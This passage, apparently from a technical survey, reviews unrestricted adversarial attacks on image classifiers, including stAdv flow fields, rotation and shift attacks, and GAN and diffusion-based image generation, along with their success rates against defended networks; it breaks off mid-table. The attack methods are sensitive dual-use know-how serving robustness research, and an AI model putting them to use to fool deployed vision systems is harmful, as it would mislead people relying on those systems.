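stAdv almost always worked against undefended networks. It produced the chosen wrong label in 99.95 to 100 percent of attempts on three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 99.56 percent of attempts against a small ResNet and 98.84 percent against a Wide ResNet with about a hundred times as many parameters.

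The movement concentrates on the edges of objects. When Xiao and colleagues made a network label a photograph of a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog and a tabby cat, nearly 90 percent of the flow lay on the bike each time. They take this as a sign that networks depend heavily on edges. They may be right, but the interpolation formula also biases the flow towards edges, because moving pixels around a smooth background barely changes the picture.

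The reported sizes of the flow are hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit. The root-mean-square displacement is 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00021 on ImageNet-style photographs. The unit can hardly be pixels for the photographs, which measure 299 by 299, because even if a single pixel did all the moving, it would move only 0.06 of a pixel. The interpolation method comes from spatial transformer networks, which measure position from −1 at one side of the image to 1 at the other. On that scale, the averages are about 0.7 pixels on MNIST, 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on the photographs. Edges will have moved further, since the averages include backgrounds that stayed almost still.

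With displacements this small, the CIFAR-10 images may not have left the norm ball, because a sharp edge can move by about 0.03 pixels within the usual budget. Xiao and colleagues do not report L-infinity distances. For photographs, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later showed in *SSTA* that at least their version of the attack can move images outside the ball. The mean squared change to a colour value was 95.7 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas it cannot exceed $8^2=64$ for an image within 8/255 of its original, or 16 for one within 4/255.

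### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues used the same two-second comparison with crowd workers as for AdvGAN. In 2,740 choices, the 93 workers picked the altered image as the more realistic one 47.01 percent of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points. Guessing would give 50 percent, which is just outside that margin, so the workers could apparently notice the changes, but not often.

People are better at spotting the changes when they have more time. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021), 77 participants looked for as long as they liked at pairs made from ten photographs and said whether the second picture was the same or slightly distorted. They called the stAdv image "the same" in 50.51 percent of cases, compared with 87.01 percent for identical pairs. Liu and colleagues gave participants 100 seconds per image and let them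 zoom in, and the participants identified more than 90 percent of the stAdv images as altered.

Viewing time probably does not fully explain the gap between these last two studies. Both groups measured LPIPS, a distance that compares the features a neural network computes from two images and that tracks human judgements fairly well. The stAdv images averaged 0.021 in the first study and 0.16 in the second, although both groups used photographs from the same collection. Details of the measurement may differ, but an attack without a hard limit can easily produce mild distortions in one implementation and obvious ones in another.

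In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) avoided this problem by imposing a limit and testing three values. Participants saw the two images one after the other, for a second each. They called the pair different in 8 percent of cases at a limit of 0.025, 17 percent at 0.05 and 37 percent at 0.1, compared with 4.1 percent for identical pairs. For L-infinity attacks in the same study, the figures were 11 percent at 4/255 and 39 percent at 8/255, so displacement at a limit of 0.05 is about as visible as pixel changes that researchers routinely allow.

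As with AdvGAN, none of these studies asked participants to name the object.

### Against defended networks

As with AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on adversarially trained networks by transferring images made against undefended networks. Across 15 combinations of network and training method, stAdv succeeded in 28.1 to 50.2 percent of attempts, compared with 1.5 to 22.8 percent for FGSM and 0.9 to 21.4 percent for Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. The results against networks trained on PGD images were as follows.

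| Defended network | FGSM | Optimisation attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, Model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, Model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Correcting for ordinary errors, as with AdvGAN, barely changes the MNIST figures, but on the Wide ResNet it leaves about 19 points for stAdv and one or two for the other attacks. As in the comparison of AT-GAN with PGD, only one attack was free to leave the norm ball. The table is therefore good evidence that the defences were narrow, but it cannot show that moving pixels fools a network more efficiently than recolouring them.

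A transfer attack also understates what an informed attacker could do. Laidlaw and colleagues ran stAdv directly on defended networks, with a hard limit on the displacement. The next table lists accuracies, and ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, stAdv | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
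| L-infinity | 86.8% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 4.6% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 22.8% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the L-infinity-trained network on roughly 94 percent of the images the network had classified correctly. The same network had 49.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so its training had worked for the changes it covered. Adversarial training on displaced images also works: when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the displacement used in training, accuracy under the original attack rose from 53.9 to 76.1 percent.

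Aydin and colleagues report much lower success for stAdv, which fooled a PGD-trained ResNet-50 only 27 percent of the time. They say their attacks on defended networks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If that budget also applied to stAdv, the displaced images had to stay inside the L-infinity ball, where training had made the network more resistant to attack, and the two results do not conflict.

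Xiao and colleagues also tested mean blur, a defence that doesn't involve training. It replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Earlier work found that blurring restored accuracy to around 70 percent on FGSM images and 80 percent on images from the optimisation attack. On stAdv images, accuracy after blurring was 45 and 50 percent for the two CIFAR-10 networks and 59 to 80 percent for the three MNIST networks. In most cases stAdv survives blurring better than the other two attacks do, though hardly at all on MNIST Model C.

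The attacker who made those images did not expect the blur. For an adaptive attack, Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the front of the network as a layer and ran stAdv on the combined network. Averaging is easy to differentiate, so the optimiser could find displacements that still fooled the classifier after blurring, and the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100 percent.

### Plain rotations and shifts

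stAdv has thousands of numbers to adjust. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker three: an angle and a shift in each direction. Their paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2019, moves the pixel at $(u,v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to the position $(u',v')$ given by

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

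The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it by roughly 10 percent of its size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels fill any space this leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues chose these ranges to keep the pictures visually similar to the originals.

They compared three ways of searching. Gradient search starts from random values and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

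| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random transformation did. Gradient search is the standard tool inside a norm ball, but an evaluator who trusted it here would have put the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 63 percent, when the true figure is below 3 percent.

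Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The surface has many small peaks, and a search that only climbs soon gets stuck on one of them. On MNIST the surface has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The researchers suggest that having so few parameters makes the problem worse. With thousands of adjustable pixel values, some direction nearly always still increases the loss, and different starting points tend to reach similar losses. This probably also explains why gradients work well for stAdv, which uses the same bilinear interpolation but lets each pixel move separately.

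A finer grid search might find more errors, because the angles that fool a network often form scattered intervals with correct answers in between. The random and grid attacks need no access to the network's parameters, and ten queries are enough to cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20 percent.

Rotations reduce accuracy much more than shifts do. In the grid search on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2 percent with shifts alone and 24.7 percent with rotations alone. The main cause cannot be that the transformations push part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues put the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on them. Accuracy under grid search was still only 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet.

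### Training and voting against rotations

Adversarial training inside the L-infinity ball raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the grid attack only from 2.8 to 6.0 percent. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under the grid attack from 26.0 to 1.2 percent, and under shifts alone from 89.8 to 34.1 percent. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

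The obvious remedy is augmentation, applying a random transformation from the allowed range to every training image. A stronger version draws ten transformations for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with worst-of-10 as the attack, and it makes training about six times slower. A third method changes only what happens at test time. It makes several copies of the image, randomly rotates each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5 percent, then classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

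| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

These accuracies were measured under grid search. Training on a somewhat wider range of transformations than the attacker could use raised the last CIFAR-10 figure to 81.5 percent. Voting works only if the network already correctly classifies most randomly transformed images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, voting lowered accuracy on untouched images from 92.6 to 80.4 percent and raised accuracy under attack to only 7.9 percent.

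Augmentation helped very little on ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on untouched images by ten points. The augmented network did better on randomly transformed images (68.6 percent) than on untouched ones (66.0 percent), perhaps because it had adapted to the black corners that rotation leaves. A CIFAR-10 test is consistent with this explanation. A network trained with black filling scored 59.9 percent under a grid attack that also used black, but 40.6 percent when the attacker filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Some of the measured robustness was therefore specific to how the training software handles borders.

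Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, disagree with Engstrom and colleagues about whether worst-of-10 training is worth the extra computation. They studied 24 transformations, including rotation, shearing, blur and simulated snow, and also had little success with gradient search. In their comparison, training on one random transformation per image matched worst-of-10 training with about a sixth of the computation. But they used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and an attack that tried 50 random settings, while Engstrom and colleagues found a gap of 20 points on all thousand classes with a grid of 775 settings. Training on one random transformation may well be enough for an easy task and a moderate attack, but fall behind on harder ones.

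### Later attacks that move pixels

Several later attacks keep stAdv's flow field but change what it acts on. People notice changes in brightness more readily than changes in colour, so Aydin and colleagues split the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, move only the colour channels, and recombine the three. Outlines stay sharp, but colours bleed slightly across them. The method omits stAdv's smoothness penalty. One version uses tanh to keep each displacement below one pixel.

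On CIFAR-10, this attack fooled an undefended network 98.1 percent of the time, or 88.8 percent with the sub-pixel limit. The stAdv attack succeeded 97.3 percent of the time. Participants called the result identical to the original 77.53 percent of the time, far more often than for stAdv. The comparison excludes images with little colour, including 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because the attack has almost nothing to move in them.

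Converting every picture to greyscale should remove the attack, since the brightness channel never changed. Aydin and colleagues consider this counterproductive because it lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7 to 86.3 percent, but that loss would be well worthwhile for a defender who expects this attack. The better objection is that an adaptive attacker would go back to moving pixels in the brightness channel too.

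Liu and colleagues' SSTA attack uses a separate network to find the most prominent object in an image, then moves pixels only within that object and limits how far they can move. If this fails, the attack enlarges the region it can alter. It fooled each of five undefended networks on at least 99.86 percent of images. Participants judged 88.98 percent of its images unmodified, even when they had 100 seconds and could zoom in.

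All of these attacks need the network's gradients. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores. In each round, the attacker draws a batch of random flow fields around a current average, queries the model with each resulting image, and shifts the average towards the flow fields that came closest to fooling it. This estimates the direction a gradient would give. The attacker applies the flow only to fine detail, which is isolated by subtracting a blurred copy of the image. The attacker also caps the displacement, starting with a small cap and raising it during the attack.

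STBA succeeded in 61.5 to 80.1 percent of attempts against four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with 1,000 queries, and in 93.3 to 98.2 percent with 10,000. On four ImageNet models, the ranges were 45.0 to 70.0 percent and 95.5 to 97.5 percent. Square Attack, a random search confined to an L-infinity ball of radius 0.05, succeeded in 20.7 to 34.1 percent of attempts on the same CIFAR-10 models with 10,000 queries. Much of STBA's advantage, which Liu and colleagues present as a gain in query efficiency, must come from the perturbation set, because all four CIFAR-10 models had trained against L-infinity changes and none against displacement. The results do show that an attacker can exploit that gap without gradients or a substitute model.

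### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The early experiments used convolutional networks, which have some tolerance for shifts because they apply the same small filters all over the image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, so moving a picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. They are no safer from flow fields. In the SSTA experiments, stAdv fooled two vision transformers, ViT-16 and Swin-B, every time.

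Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured the effect of shifts alone. They shifted each ImageNet picture by up to six pixels in each direction, wrapping pixels that left one side around to the other, and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly at all 169 positions. Accuracy fell from 82.0 to 70.9 percent for XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, and from 70.4 to 50.9 percent for the smaller XCiT-Nano. The shifts were less than 3 percent of the image's width, much smaller than those Engstrom and colleagues allowed.

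Much of the sensitivity comes from aliasing. When a network reduces the resolution of its internal image by keeping every second value, a shift of one position changes which values it keeps, and fine detail can come out quite differently. Before each reduction, Michaeli and Soudry filtered out detail too fine for the lower resolution, and they treated the network's nonlinear steps similarly. They also made the transformer's attention, which combines information from different patches, independent of absolute position. Worst-case accuracy rose to 81.3 percent for the small model and 69.9 percent for the nano model, within a point of their accuracy on unshifted images. Training the small model took 487 hours instead of 69.

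Michaeli and Soudry also tested shifts in which part of the scene leaves the frame, since a camera doesn't wrap a picture around its edges. Their model again did best, and a standard ViT's performance fell the most. For shifts of a fraction of a pixel, however, the standard ViT was more robust than the ordinary versions of transformers with convolutional parts.

Larger rotations remain a problem for models with much broader training. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns general-purpose features without labels, on dividing photographs into objects. The experimenters transformed each photograph, computed its features, reversed the transformation on the features and passed them to a fixed classifier. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 for a quarter turn and to 0.476 for a vertical flip. It fell only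 to 0.760 when they shifted the image so that pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. These are not worst-case results, because the experimenters did not search for a damaging angle, but a quarter turn is far larger than the 30 degrees of the earlier study.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a related weakness. *RotBench* (August 2025) tests whether these models can identify how far an image has been rotated, using images filtered to remove those with ambiguous orientation. The models could identify upright images, and the stronger ones could identify upside-down images, but none could reliably distinguish a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. Newer models may do better. The benchmark also measures a different ability from the classifier tests, since a model may correctly name a sideways dog without identifying which way the image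 was turned.

The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests whether a model's description of an image stays the same when the image is rotated. Descriptions by Gemma-3, an open model from Google, became inconsistent or contradictory. The thesis reports that fine-tuning on rotated images corrected these failures completely, judged by whether the people and the scene in the description stayed the same. But the test used a fixed set of rotations, and the result may not hold against an attacker who can choose the rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented ImageNet network was 68.6 percent accurate on random rotations and shifts, but only 32.9 percent accurate when an attacker could choose among 775 of them.

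## How do generative models make adversarial images without a norm bound?

An attacker who rotates or warps a photograph, however much, is still altering an existing image. Song and colleagues wanted to model an attacker who creates a new one. In their example, some attackers add stickers or graffiti to an existing stop sign, but another might manufacture a new sign, in a different font or size, that drivers recognise and a classifier misclassifies. To find such images, Song and colleagues searched among the images that a generative model can produce.

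### The definition and what it lets in

Write $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ for the label people give an image, and $f(x)$ for the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

A norm-bounded example also needs an original $x'$ in the test set $\mathcal{T}$ that the classifier gets right:

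$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x\in\mathcal{O} : \exists\, x'\in\mathcal{T},\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The wider definition also includes ordinary mistakes. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) counts every misclassified real photograph as an adversarial example, even with no attacker involved. Any classifier that makes mistakes therefore has some unrestricted adversarial examples, so producing one is not a new finding. The useful measurements are how easily an attacker can find them and how much a defence slows the search.

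### Searching a GAN for errors

Song and colleagues used an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator $g(z,y)$ takes a label $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code. An auxiliary classifier $c$ is trained alongside the discriminator to label images, and the generator's training rewards images that $c$ assigns to the requested label. Given the label 4 and different codes, the trained generator produces differently written 4s.

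The attacker keeps the generator fixed and adjusts only the code. To get a picture of class $y_s$ that the target classifier labels $y_t$, the attacker starts from a random code $z^0$ and lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_t\mid x) + \lambda_1\,d(z) - \lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x).$$

Here $x=g(z,y_s)$ is the generated picture. To find $d(z)$, the attacker measures how far each number in the code has moved from its value in $z^0$, subtracts an allowance $\epsilon$, counts any negative result as zero, and averages the results.

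The term with $f$ falls as the target classifier grows more confident in the wrong label. The term with $d$ penalises codes far from the random start, since otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same picture. The term with $c$ falls when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the requested class. This classifier substitutes for a human judge during the search, and Song and colleagues hoped that $c$ and $f$ would make different mistakes. If they share a weakness, the search can exploit it, and the image's true label may change.

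Their explanation of why the search succeeds is similar to a common one for pixel attacks. Suppose the classifier's score depends roughly linearly on the code, as $w\cdot z+b$. Shifting every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so tiny shifts add up to a large change when there are many coordinates.

A second version of the attack adds trainable noise $\tau$ to the picture:

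$$g(z,y)+\epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The tanh keeps each pixel's change within $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, so the attacker also searches an L-infinity ball centred on a generated image. If the generator were a lookup table that returned test images, this would be an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

### What the success rates count

Five crowd workers labelled each generated image, and they could also reject it as illegitimate or as belonging to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the workers' majority votes matched the official labels 99.6 percent of the time.

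Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. They also attacked three adversarially trained networks: the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one that read house numbers (SVHN), and one that classified celebrity faces by gender (CelebA). For the certified classifiers, the norm-bounded column gives an upper limit on the success rate of any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1. For the other networks, it gives the success rate of actual attacks.

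| Defended classifier | Norm-bounded attack | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not tested |
| Kolter and Wong, MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not tested |
| Mądry, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the certified tests, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit, all of which fooled the classifier by construction. The 88.8 percent is the share in which people still saw the intended digit, so it depends heavily on the quality of the generator's images. That share was 57.3 percent for the digit 1 and 96.3 percent for the digit 8. The 5.8 percent is the share of real digits on which a norm-bounded attack could possibly succeed.

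The certificates still hold, because each one covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to one particular image. None of them covers a generated 4 that differs from every certified digit by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. The generated 4 might qualify for its own certificate, which would prove that small changes to the image don't change the classifier's answer, though that answer is wrong.

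An attacker could also fool these classifiers by enlarging the norm ball. Song and colleagues ran PGD with limits of 0.31 and 0.2, and it succeeded 86.0 and 83.5 percent of the time. They showed workers an attacked image beside a real digit and asked which was artificial. Workers correctly picked the PGD images 92.9 and 87.6 percent of the time, and the generated ones 76.8 and 78.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the generated digits were harder to spot than the PGD images, but workers still usually spotted them.

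The images transferred only moderately to other networks. Song and colleagues tested those that fooled the Mądry network and had passed the workers' vote. A copy of the network without adversarial training classified 95.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent of normal digits. The two certified classifiers classified 77.1 and 84.3 percent correctly. Most of these images therefore exploit mistakes specific to one network, and the other networks' correct classifications are some reassurance that the workers' labels are right.

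Adding noise lowered the undefended copy's accuracy to 78.3 percent and the Kolter and Wong classifier's to 63.0 percent, but made no difference to the Raghunathan classifier. The noise limit was 0.3, three times the distance the certificates cover, so the noise may have contributed more to these drops than the generator did.

Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, used the same kind of search on an existing GAN that draws company logos, looking for codes whose logos traffic-sign detectors report as signs. A person sees a logo on a billboard, so the correct answer is "no sign". Instead of using an auxiliary classifier, they penalised codes whose mean and variance drifted from those of the random numbers the GAN had trained on, because pictures from unusual codes look unnatural.

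### From noise to a picture

GANs draw digits and faces well but have more trouble with the thousand classes of ImageNet, and most later attacks use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

and a network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. Rearranging the formula turns a noise prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

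$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes part of it and repeats. The early steps set the layout and the later ones fill in detail. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of these attacks, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, then decodes it into pixels. A text prompt specifies what the image should show.

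DDIM, a common sampling method, adds no fresh randomness as it runs, so it can also run approximately backwards. This inversion turns a photograph into a noisy latent from which the model can nearly reproduce it. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, a 2025 paper that presents the APA attack, explains that editing starts from an inverted latent, while generation starts from random noise. An evaluator can compare an edited photograph with its original, but a generated image has no original, so the prompt is the only evidence of its intended label.

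### Editing a given photograph

DiffAttack, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, inverts a photograph through the last 5 of 20 denoising steps and then adjusts the latent. Each of 30 rounds decodes the latent into an image, passes this to a substitute classifier, and follows the gradient back through the denoising steps. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

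- the negative of the classifier's loss on the true label, which falls as the answer gets worse;
- the variance of the diffusion model's cross-attention, which records how strongly each part of the picture is linked to the object's name in the prompt;
- the squared change in its self-attention, which records how parts of the picture relate to each other and so captures structure.

Lowering the variance of the diffusion model's attention spreads it evenly over the picture, so it no longer concentrates on the object. Chen and colleagues reason that an image that disrupts this attention as well as fooling the classifier will transfer better. The attack has no cap on pixel distance, but the number of inverted steps acts as a rough limit, because inverting further lets the attacker alter the layout as well as the detail.

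With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, DiffAttack cut the average accuracy of ten other networks from 89.4 to 39.2 percent, while S²I-FGSM, an attack limited to small pixel changes, cut it to 40.9 percent. With ConvNeXt as the substitute, S²I-FGSM did slightly better than DiffAttack (20.5 against 22.2 percent), and with Inception-v3 another norm-bounded attack lowered accuracy by seven points more than DiffAttack did. Dropping the norm bound thus added little to the attack's success, but it did produce more natural images as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is lower when they are more alike. In the ConvNeXt test, FID was 73.3 for DiffAttack and 99.4 for S²I-FGSM, against 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. However, FID describes a whole collection and doesn't measure whether a particular image still matches its label.

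ACA, another attack from 2023, runs a version of PGD on Stable Diffusion's latents, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026). It changes photographs far more than DiffAttack does. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of about 0.38 for ACA and 0.14 for DiffAttack, and *SCA* (2024) gives 0.60 for ACA. *SCA* attributes such changes to the inversion, which is only approximate, and to the denoising, which can turn a small shift in the latent into a large one in the picture. In one published example, ACA added a second aircraft to a photograph of one.

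Computing gradients through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory because the computer normally stores every intermediate result. Pan and colleagues' IDATA attack makes the steps exactly invertible, so the computer can recalculate these results when needed, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. The attack also alters only the coarse content of the latent. Against ordinary networks, it does only slightly better than DiffAttack, for example averaging 62.7 percent versus 60.9 percent with a ResNet-50 as the substitute.

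The difference is larger against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to clean it before classification. DiffPure lowered the success rate of one norm-bounded attack by 52.4 points, DiffAttack's by 13.9 and IDATA's by 6.8. The attackers did not adapt their methods to the defence. The DiffAttack and IDATA images had already been through a diffusion model, which probably left DiffPure less to remove.

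### Generating a new image

AdvDiff, by Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), starts from noise and steers the denoising in two directions at once. In the notation of Collins and colleagues, each step follows

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \bar p(x_t\mid y)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(\tilde y\mid x_t).$$

The gradient on the left moves the image towards the true class $y$, which the diffusion model has learned to generate. The gradient on the right moves it towards any image the target classifier labels $\tilde y$, with a strength $s$ that the attacker sets.

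Collins and colleagues object that AdvDiff leaves this freedom mostly unused. An ordinary classifier's gradient points to the nearest image that fools it, and reaching that image usually takes only a faint change. The result looks almost the same as the image the diffusion model would have generated from the same noise without the attack. If they are right, AdvDiff in effect generates a new image and then perturbs it slightly. The result still lies outside the norm ball of any test photograph, because the unperturbed image is itself new.

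The NatADiff attack adds guidance towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The idea is that classifiers often rely on cues that merely accompany an object, so a burger with something banana-like about it should fool many of them. NatADiff also averages the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the image, since faint perturbations rarely survive rotation or cropping. It occasionally adds noise back and repeats some steps, which repairs damage to the image. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds.

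With a ResNet-50 as the substitute model, nine networks, including the ResNet-50 itself, misclassified an average of 68.2 percent of NatADiff's images, compared with 52.9 percent for ACA, 47.2 percent for DiffAttack and 17.6 percent for PGD. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even if people would give it the same label as the network, such as "banana". They acknowledge a related problem in their targeted attacks on the largest network, ViT-H, where visible artefacts inflated the success rate.

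Another difficulty is the baseline error rate. The networks misclassify 5.7 percent of the real photographs, but they may well misclassify more generated images even without an attack. The results for AdvDiff-style guidance suggest this. Its targeted images fooled networks other than the substitute 26 to 40 percent of the time, and the rates were similar whichever substitute the attacker used. If the guidance adds only a faint perturbation, it should transfer about as badly as PGD, which rarely exceeded 12 percent. The simplest explanation is that classifiers get around three in ten of these generated images wrong even without an attack. About half of NatADiff's success on other networks would then come from the generator rather than the attack.

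Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*. They generate laser scans of street scenes that mislead networks labelling each point, and produce every scan twice from the same starting noise, once with the adversarial guidance and once without. Any difference in the network's errors is then due to the guidance.

### Searching with the target's answers

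The attacks so far need gradients, from either the target or a substitute. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, assume an attacker who can only submit images and read the probabilities that come back. They invert a photograph as DiffAttack does, then alternate between denoising steps and short searches for a better latent. Their most effective search estimates a gradient from $q$ random directions $u_k$:

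$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the strongest wrong label and $\eta$ is a small step. Directions that raise $S$ get a positive weight, and those that lower it get a negative one. The attacker moves the latent by the sign of $\hat g$ and keeps each search's change within 0.1 per coordinate. That cap applies to the latent and sets no limit on the final pixels.

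With 720 queries per image, the attack cut average accuracy over eleven networks from 89.4 to 12.1 percent. With half as many queries, it cut accuracy to 21.3 percent. APA, the strongest query-free attack in the comparison, cut accuracy to 17.7 percent, but its images had a worse FID (72.0 against 59.6, where lower is better). The new attack has an advantage because it uses the target network's outputs, while APA relies on a substitute model.

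The attacker can also steer the denoising towards the class that currently ranks second. At the stronger of two settings, this lowered accuracy to 6.1 percent but raised FID to 67.4. Steering without the latent search left a ResNet-50 at 85.2 percent accuracy, so the search causes most of the drop.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes the Adversarial Scenario Attack, which searches over plain-language editing instructions. A language model, Gemma 4, is given the photograph and generates three instructions, one to change the background, one to change the weather, and one to change a material or colour. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out each instruction, and the attacker submits the edited image to the target classifier. An edit's score is the target's confidence in the strongest wrong label minus its confidence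 in the correct one, so a positive score means the target misclassifies the image. Gemma is then given the best and worst edits and generates more specific ones. A greedy procedure combines edits, keeping a combination only if it raises the score. The search stops after 100 queries.

It succeeded on 77.9 to 94.1 percent of images against six ordinary ImageNet networks, and successful attacks took 9 to 15 queries on average. On one of these networks, Swin, it succeeded on 89.3 percent of images, while none of the four earlier query attacks exceeded 24 percent. Most of those earlier attacks were designed for norm-bounded changes, so the gap again reflects differences in the changes each attack is allowed to make as well as in how well it searches.

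It is less certain that the edited pictures keep their labels. Gemma proposes the edits and checks that the main object is still present, and no person labelled the results. The attack excludes answers that match an ImageNet class named in the instruction. But ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred dog breeds, partly by their coats, so recolouring an animal could change its correct label.

Song, Go and Jung also tested whether each instruction works on other photographs by applying it, unchanged, to 50 new images of the same class. Instructions found by attacking Swin produced errors on 43.4 percent of images, averaged over eleven networks, but on 36.7 percent for Swin itself. They evidently exploit difficulties that many classifiers share. Some of these errors would occur without an attack, since the count appears to include photographs that a network would misclassify unedited. Instructions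 from a simpler version of the method, without the guided search, already produced errors on 31.1 percent.

### The defended models in these tests

Every one of these ImageNet attacks comes with results against "robust" or adversarially trained models. The table shows how many images those models misclassified.

| Attack | Queries to the defended model | Defended models | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
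| DiffAttack | none | four | 52.2% |
| IDATA | none | four | 62.8% |
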